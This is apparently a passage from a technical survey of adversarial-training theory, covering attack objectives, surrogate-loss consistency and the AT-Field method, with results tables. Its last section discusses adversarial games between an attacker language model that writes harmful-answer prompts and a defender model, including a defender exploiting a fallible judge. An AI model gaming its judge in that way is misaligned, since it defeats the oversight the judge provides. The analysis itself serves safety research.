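Balcan and colleagues tested the theory on data like those of Tsipras and colleagues. One feature equals the label with probability 70%, and another 2,000 features have means of ±0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. With an attack budget of 0.02, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. The method they call optimal adversarial training, which recalculates the attack whenever the weights change, reached 70% both on unaltered data and under attack, the same accuracy as the one robust feature alone.

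Accuracy on unaltered data was perfect, whereas in the table above it collapses every other round. This is probably because the weights started with different signs. In any round, about half of the weak features then have a perturbed mean of 0.03 and get large positive weights, while the others have a mean of −0.01 and get smaller negative ones. On unaltered inputs, the positive weights outweigh the negative ones, so the classification is correct. The positive weights were indeed larger than the negative ones after training.

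They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. At a budget of 64/255, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for the optimal version. At 96/255, the figures were 0% and about 50%. At 128/255, both fell to zero, although a classifier that always gave the same answer would have been right about half the time.

These classifiers took five gradient steps between attacks. With one step, the two methods did about equally well. With two steps, the accuracy of alternating training under attack was 10 percentage points lower, and with three it was almost 20 points lower. Balcan and colleagues call this surprising, but for a linear classifier the methods are identical when each attack is followed by a single step. Adversarial training of networks also normally calculates a new attack for each update. The cycle is therefore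 a good argument against training for long on old perturbations, but weaker evidence that the usual procedure fails to converge. For linear classifiers, the usual procedure has a convex objective, so small enough steps approach the minimum, but there is no such guarantee for networks.

### When a high loss is not an error

Even an attacker who always finds the highest loss may miss errors. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, illustrate this with an attacker who can choose between two perturbations. With ten classes, their example might look like this:

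| Perturbation | Probability of true class | Highest probability of another class | Cross-entropy | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | no |
| B | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | yes |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A, which doesn't fool the classifier. The loss depends only on the probability of the true class, but the classifier makes an error only when another class has a higher probability.

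They propose that the attacker should maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the true one. If f_j is the network's score for class j, the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big],\qquad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

The BETA attack runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the highest margin, δ*. If that margin is positive, δ* causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. The learner still minimises cross-entropy, so the two players have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

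The usual surrogate objective, min-max cross-entropy, gives an upper bound on adversarial risk. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because its true class can have a probability of at most one half. The adversarial risk is therefore at most the objective divided by ln 2. Robey and colleagues go too far when they say that this objective voids all guarantees about robustness, and Mądry and colleagues had already pointed out that a small adversarial loss guarantees robustness. Maximizing the loss can still miss a possible error, but this problem is smaller with few classes. A correctly classified input has a loss of at most ln K for K classes, which is 2.3 for ten. With two classes, maximizing the loss always produces an error if one is possible, so an attacker that maximizes the loss is equivalent to one that seeks errors.

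The argument is stronger when the objective isn't close to zero, as on CIFAR-10, and when a researcher uses an attack to measure robustness. If the attack stops at perturbation A, the researcher would count the image as safe.

Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested each with five attacks. The last two columns give the lowest of the five accuracies, since a network's true accuracy under attack can't be higher than that. The best checkpoint is the one that did best on separate validation images, and the last checkpoint is the network at the end of training.

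| Training method | Unaltered images, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, BETA's advantage over MART, another form of adversarial training, is only half a percentage point. The advantage grows to about four points by the end of training because BETA largely avoids robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images falls as training continues.

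Robey and colleagues attribute this benefit to the corrected objective. But BETA also searches once for each wrong class, so it does about nine times as much computation per image on CIFAR-10 as a single search with the same number of steps. Running nine searches with cross-entropy and keeping the most damaging result would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra computation. The learner's update also treats the best attack, δ*, as fixed. This is harmless when both players use the same loss, because a small shift in the best attack hardly changes that loss. When they use different losses, the shift does affect the learner's loss, and the update ignores this effect.

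Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. The networks' accuracy under BETA, with 30 steps and one starting point, was within 0.2 percentage points of their accuracy under AutoAttack, with 100 steps and five restarts. The theory explains why attacks aimed at particular wrong classes work well, but BETA doesn't improve much on existing attacks of this kind. One of them matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps.

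The most robust of the nine networks kept 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is further evidence against the 67.5% limit that Zhang and Sun gave for a budget a quarter as large.

### When a low surrogate loss is enough

The learner's use of a surrogate loss raises a separate question, even with two classes and a perfect attacker. Does minimizing the surrogate loss under attack also minimize the adversarial risk?

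For two classes, we can write the loss as φ(y f(x)), where f(x) is the classifier's score and its sign is the prediction. A loss is consistent if the error always approaches its lowest possible value when the surrogate risk does. Without an attacker, every convex loss that slopes downwards at zero is consistent, including the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes.

With an attacker, far fewer losses qualify. Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed proved that φ is consistent under attack for every distribution exactly when

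$$\inf_\alpha\ \tfrac12\big[\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha)\big]\ <\ \varphi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest average loss at a point where both classes are equally likely. The condition requires some nonzero score to have a lower average loss there than a score of zero. No convex loss can satisfy it, because the average of a convex function's values at α and −α is never below its value at 0.

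Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes a counterexample by Meunier and co-workers. Both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball of radius ε. Suppose the score is −0.01 at the centre and 0.01 everywhere else. The attacker can make every prediction wrong by moving inputs to the centre or away from it, so the adversarial risk is 100%. A constant classifier would have a risk of 50%. Yet the logistic loss under attack is 0.698, close to its minimum of 0.693. Moving the scores closer to zero brings the loss arbitrarily near that minimum, but the adversarial risk stays at 100%.

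Margin-based attacks like BETA don't solve this problem. With two classes, Robey's formulation is the same as the usual one, so the counterexample applies to both.

Such failures depend on the distribution. Frank proved that if the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker remains consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. An equivalent condition is that some optimal attack leaves no probability at points where the two classes are equally likely.

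Her earlier example with uniform inputs, where every threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 was optimal, violates this condition. After the optimal attack, the two classes are equally common throughout this interval, so a classifier must score zero there to minimize the surrogate risk. A classifier with tiny positive scores on the left half and tiny negative scores on the right half has nearly optimal surrogate risk. But it makes the same predictions as the combined rule, so its adversarial risk is 55% instead of 40%.

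If two equally common classes follow one-dimensional Gaussian distributions with the same variance, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy as long as ε is less than half the distance between the means. The logistic loss is therefore consistent in this case.

Consistency only describes the limit, but Frank also bounds how far the adversarial risk can be from its minimum when the surrogate risk has not yet reached its own minimum. If some classifier makes no errors under attack, the adversarial risk is at most the surrogate risk divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, a surrogate risk of 0.01 then guarantees an adversarial risk of at most about 1.4%.

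If errors are unavoidable, she looks at the data after an optimal attack. Suppose the probability of class +1 differs from one half by at least a at almost every point. Then

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R_\varepsilon^*\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{excess surrogate risk}}{\varphi(0)-C(\tfrac12-a)},$$

where C(p) is the lowest average loss at a point where class +1 has probability p. For the logistic loss and a = 1/4, this multiplies the excess surrogate risk by 20. A surrogate risk that is 0.01 above its minimum then only guarantees an adversarial risk within 20 percentage points of the optimum. As a approaches zero, the multiplier grows without limit. A third bound covers distributions for which no positive a exists but the classifier is still unique up to degeneracy. It does go to zero with the excess surrogate risk, but more slowly when the attack makes a lot of the data nearly ambiguous.

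One could avoid the problem with a non-convex loss that satisfies the condition for every distribution, such as

$$\varphi(\alpha)=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\,1-\alpha/\rho)\big).$$

An earlier result by Frank gives a multiplier of 1 for this loss. But the loss is flat for every misclassified input, so gradient descent can't use those inputs to improve the classifier. The bounds also assume the learner can choose any function as its score, so they don't account for the limits of a particular network or a finite training set. Frank leaves open whether the bounds are the best possible.

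### A game among training images

*AT-Field*, a 2026 conference paper by Xu, Li and colleagues, models adversarial training as a game with a different set of players. Each training image is a player, and its objective is to lower the loss of its own batch, the small group of images that the network uses for one update. Images in the same batch share a payoff, so gradient descent works well for them. Images in different batches can conflict, particularly if the network represents them similarly but they have different labels, because raising the probability of one label then lowers the probability of the other. Adversarial examples make these conflicts more common, because an attack moves an image towards the network's representation of another class.

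AT-Field's remedy is to train conflicting images together. For each attacked image, it finds the unaltered training image with the most similar representation and adds that image's loss with a weight of 10%. To save time, it updates the stored representations only every 100 steps.

They present the conflict as a reason why training may never converge, but conflicting batches don't by themselves prevent convergence. Suppose one batch has the loss (θ − 1)² and the next has (θ + 1)², so the sum of the losses is smallest at θ = 0. If updates alternate between the two batches with a step size of 0.1, θ ends up switching between about −0.11 and 0.11. With a step size of 0.01, it ends up within about 0.01 of zero. Reducing the step size during training, as is usual, therefore largely removes this kind of cycle.

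On CIFAR-10, they added AT-Field to TDAT, a fast method that attacks with a single gradient step. These are the results at the best checkpoint:

| Data and method | Unaltered images | Projected gradient descent, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TDAT | 82.25% | 55.90% | 48.33% |
| CIFAR-10, with AT-Field | 83.07% | 56.73% | 48.58% |
| CIFAR-100, TDAT | 57.32% | 33.06% | 26.61% |
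| CIFAR-100, with AT-Field | 59.41% | 33.89% | 26.51% |

Accuracy on unaltered images improved by one to two percentage points. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest test, practically didn't change. It rose by 0.25 points on CIFAR-10, or 25 of the 10,000 test images, and fell slightly on CIFAR-100. Training also took 20–50% more computation.

Xu and colleagues found that the improvement disappeared when they paired attacked images with random or dissimilar ones. This supports the matching rule, but not necessarily the explanation in terms of cycles. Giving the matched images more weight mostly made the network behave like one trained for ordinary accuracy. At a weight of 50%, it correctly classified 87.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but only 40.5% under AutoAttack.

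### Language models as attacker and defender

Two language models can play the same kind of game. The attacker writes prompts intended to draw out a harmful answer, the defender replies, and a judge, often a third model, decides who won. The attacker and defender then both learn from the result.

If prompts and answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of each, so the ordinary minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. At equilibrium, no prompt available to the attacker would produce a harmful answer, because the defender can always hold the rate of harmful answers at zero by refusing. But a defender that refuses everything also satisfies this, much as a constant classifier can be optimal under attack. Rewarding the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests rules out blanket refusal, but the defender may then give some harmful answers at equilibrium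 in exchange for more helpful ones.

Several assumptions behind the classifier theorems do not hold here. The attacker can write an entirely new prompt, so there is no original input with a known label and no budget ε that limits the change. Optimal transport bounds and the adversarial Bayes classifier both depend on that budget. The payoff comes from a judge that can be wrong, and either model may learn to exploit its mistakes. The argument that a single classifier is as good as a mixture applies only when there are two possible answers, whereas a language model chooses among an enormous number of texts.

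Even if an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. Two models that keep adapting to each other's latest behaviour could cycle like the linear classifiers above, and a defender that beats its training partner may still fail against prompts that the partner never learned to write. A falling success rate for the training attacker is therefore weak evidence of an equilibrium. A better test would be to freeze the defender and train new attackers against it from scratch.
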